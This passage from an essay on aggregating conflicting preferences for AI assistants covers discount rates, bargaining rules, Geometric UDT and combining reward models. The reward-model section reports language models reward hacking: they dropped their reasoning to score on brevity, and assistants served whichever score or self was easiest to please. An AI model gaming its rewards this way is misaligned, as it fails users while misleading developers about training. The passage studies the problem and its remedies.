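Averaging the two fractions first would make the assistant consistent, but it could then override both selves. Suppose one self cares only about today and the other counts every day equally, so the average fraction is 0.5. The first self prefers getting 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6 over three days to a steady 1 a day, because it gets more today. The second also prefers the uneven plan, because it totals 3.1 instead of 3. But the assistant counts the days at 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so it chooses the steady plan, which scores 1.75 against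 1.7. Jackson and Yariv show that some conflict of this kind arises whenever the group uses a constant fraction that none of its members has.

If the group may instead discount in any pattern over time, it must use a weighted sum to respect unanimity. The group is then biased towards the present whenever the sum gives weight to more than one member. If the members' discount fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum gives date $t$ a weight of $1/t$, which is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists use to describe impulsive people.

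An assistant can avoid reversing its plans if it keeps scoring everything from the standpoint of the first day. In the example with 10 and 15, it then waits as planned, but the patient self's weight grows relative to the impatient self's by a factor of 1.6 a day. After ten days the ratio is about 110 to 1. Weight shifts towards the better forecaster in a similar way, but here a self gains weight by being more patient.

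Like the theorems about conflicting beliefs, this one doesn't apply to the unanimity rule. It also doesn't rule out a sum with fixed weights in Carroll and colleagues' model, where the selves add up rewards without discounting them.

### Bargaining from a baseline

Bargaining rules keep the vetoes and the baseline and add a way to share the gains. In the running example, the lotteries that both selves accept lie on a straight line, and maximizing the Nash product selects the midpoint. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which also doesn't depend on each self's units, selects the same point. It gives every self the same fraction of the largest gain that self could get without pushing another below the baseline.

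The two rules differ when one self can use only a little of what is available. Suppose an assistant frees up three hours a week for a woman's gardening self and her reading self, but her garden is so small that it needs only one hour. If each hour is worth one point to either self, the Nash product gives gardening its full hour and leaves two for reading. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each self the same fraction of the most it could use, which is one hour for gardening and three for reading, so gardening gets 45 minutes. People will disagree about which is fairer, and the unanimity rule permits both.

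Bargaining also carries over any unfairness in the baseline. Suppose doing nothing becomes worth 0 to self 2 instead of 4, and nothing else changes. Maximizing the Nash product then raises the probability of A from 0.47 to 0.81, and self 2's expected total falls from 6.17 to 4.17 because it now has more to lose if the assistant does nothing. Between people, this rewards anyone who can make a breakdown in negotiations painful for the other side. Selves seldom threaten each other, but a company can have much the same effect by making its product painful to give up.

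### Hypotheses about what people value

*Geometric UDT*, a 2025 essay, applies the Nash product to competing hypotheses about human values. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a complete policy using its initial probabilities and doesn't revise them as evidence comes in.

In the essay's example, an extremely powerful AI thinks humans are equally likely to value only rainbows or only puppies. It will learn which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. A policy of making whichever humans value has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. The AI therefore acts on what it learns, even though it chose its policy in advance.

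This changes if the hypotheses are "nosy neighbours", the essay's term for values that also depend on what the AI would have done if the other hypothesis had been true. A detailed simulation of the other world could give such values something to apply to. If both worlds matter equally under each hypothesis, always making rainbows is worth 200 when humans value rainbows and nothing when they value puppies, or 100 in expectation. Acting on what the AI learns is still worth 95, so it makes rainbows even after discovering that humans want puppies.

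*Geometric UDT* prevents this by treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses, with acting on what the AI learns as the baseline. The puppy hypothesis gets 90 from the baseline and nothing from rainbows everywhere, so the bargain rules out the switch. In this example neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the AI keeps the baseline.

A commenter objected that if humans really care equally about both worlds, making only rainbows is correct, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. The reply was that bargaining protects people's true values whatever they are, while maximizing the sum could leave those values entirely unsatisfied.

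That protection can still have a strange result. Suppose the puppy world's resources could produce 300 points' worth of rainbows, and the rainbow world's could produce 270 points' worth of puppies. The score under each hypothesis then triples if the AI fills each world with what the other world's people want. If the puppy world is the real one, its people love puppies but get rainbows, in exchange for puppies in a world that doesn't exist.

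The product also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites, like the two Bobs. It is then zero for every policy that both accept, so it can't distinguish an improvement for a third hypothesis from the baseline. The unanimity rule does better because it would discard the baseline in favour of that improvement. The essay suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" chosen to include human values with very high probability, but someone must then decide which hypotheses to leave out.

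The other weakness, which a commenter spotted, is that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the running example, an option that made each self lose 10 points would have a product of 100, far above C's 2. So a designer has to apply the vetoes before multiplying.

### Combining reward models in training

Developers of language models often score each answer in several ways and add up the scores. The resulting systems sometimes improve whichever score is easiest to raise, like the assistant that found it easier to soothe Alice than to help her eat well.

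*Multi-Reward Hacking (2026)* tests this on two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for brevity. Short, correct answers exist, but under the conventional ways of combining rewards, the models learned to answer without working out the problem. Before training, at least one of four attempts was correct on 14 per cent of the test problems for the smaller model and 8 per cent for the larger. After training, the range was still only 14 to 22 per cent. Giving brevity less weight could delay the collapse but didn't reliably prevent it.

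Maximin would reward only the lower of the two scores, so the models would gain nothing from short, wrong answers. But they would have had little to learn from at first, because only 0.6 and 0.3 per cent of their original answers were both correct and short. The experiment is therefore better evidence against simply adding the scores than for maximin.

A less drastic remedy is to move weight towards whichever score lags. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights during training according to how far each score falls short, how unstable it is and how much it has recently improved. This produced more balanced scores and better performance than fixed weights did on structured reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended tasks. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement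 Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) addresses a related problem with sums, where several good scores can hide one unacceptable score. For example, an answer with scores of 9, 9, 9 and −10 beats one with four 4s, by 17 to 16. The paper proposes transforming the scores before adding them, so that improving a very low score counts for more than improving one that is already good.

Averaging does work well when several reward models are imperfect measurements of the same thing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment (2026)* proves that a system trained on the average gets closer to one trained on the true reward as the number of models grows, provided their errors are unbiased. If the models share a bias, the system converges on the biased reward instead. For example, if each model scores 2 points too high and also has an independent random error of about 3 points, averaging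 nine of them reduces the random error to about 1 point but leaves the 2 points of bias. Shared bias is a real concern because developers often build all the models in such a group from the same base model.

These experiments suggest that an assistant adding up estimated scores would tend to serve whichever self it found easiest to please. They don't establish how to treat selves, because a brevity score has no claim to fair treatment and developers may discard it if it makes the answers worse.

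### When overriding a veto makes sense

The man with the transplanted kidney is a good test of the rival rules because unanimity served him so badly. Suppose his usual self scores life with the reminders at 100 and life without them at 0, while his resentful self scores them at −51 and −50. Maximizing the sum sends all the reminders, and minimax regret sends 99 per cent of them. Maximin sends none, because the resentful self is the worst off either way and the reminders lower its score by a point. The Nash product also sends none, because it still lets either self veto them. The sum and minimax regret therefore protect the kidney, but they also show Bob the most conspiracy theories.

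Sen's idea of partial comparability can separate the two cases. The designer could override a veto only if the gains outweigh the loss at every plausible exchange rate between the selves. Even if a point for the usual self is worth only a tenth of a point for the resentful one, the gain from the reminders outweighs the loss 10 to 1. But if believing Bob's points are worth half as much as natural Bob's, his gain of 200 no longer outweighs natural Bob's loss of 110, so natural Bob keeps his veto. Tired Diana keeps hers too, since her numbers are the same.

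Summing the scores works only if the assistant can't inflate them. If conspiracy theories led the Bob who believes them to score them at a million, they would pass easily. The sum is therefore better than unanimity when unanimity would let one self's small loss block a very large gain for the others, and that gain doesn't come from changing how the person scores things.

Maximin makes more sense when the designer can tell which self is worst off and that self is in serious trouble. It can then help a despairing self even if this makes a contented one a little worse off, whereas under unanimity the contented self would veto the help. It would be a poor rule for the transplant patient, whose resentful self is the worst off but has almost nothing at stake.

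Minimax regret suits an assistant that has several guesses about one stable set of preferences and must act before it can find out which is right. Setting aside a wrong guess harms nobody, and limiting the largest possible mistake makes sense. If the guesses also come with reliable probabilities, or if they are measurements with independent errors, averaging is usually better. Neither argument applies to the two Bobs, because the assistant's actions determine which of them exists.

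Pettigrew's weights are most convincing when a person sets them herself, before the choice changes her. Aneri can give her future self as a police officer 40 per cent of the weight and take responsibility for doing so. An assistant that chose the same figure for her would be deciding how much her present objection counts.

Bargaining supplements unanimity more than it replaces it, because it never overrides a veto, even when every plan hurts some self. It is worth adding when several plans benefit every self and the designer doesn't want to leave the choice among them to chance or to whoever pays a commission.
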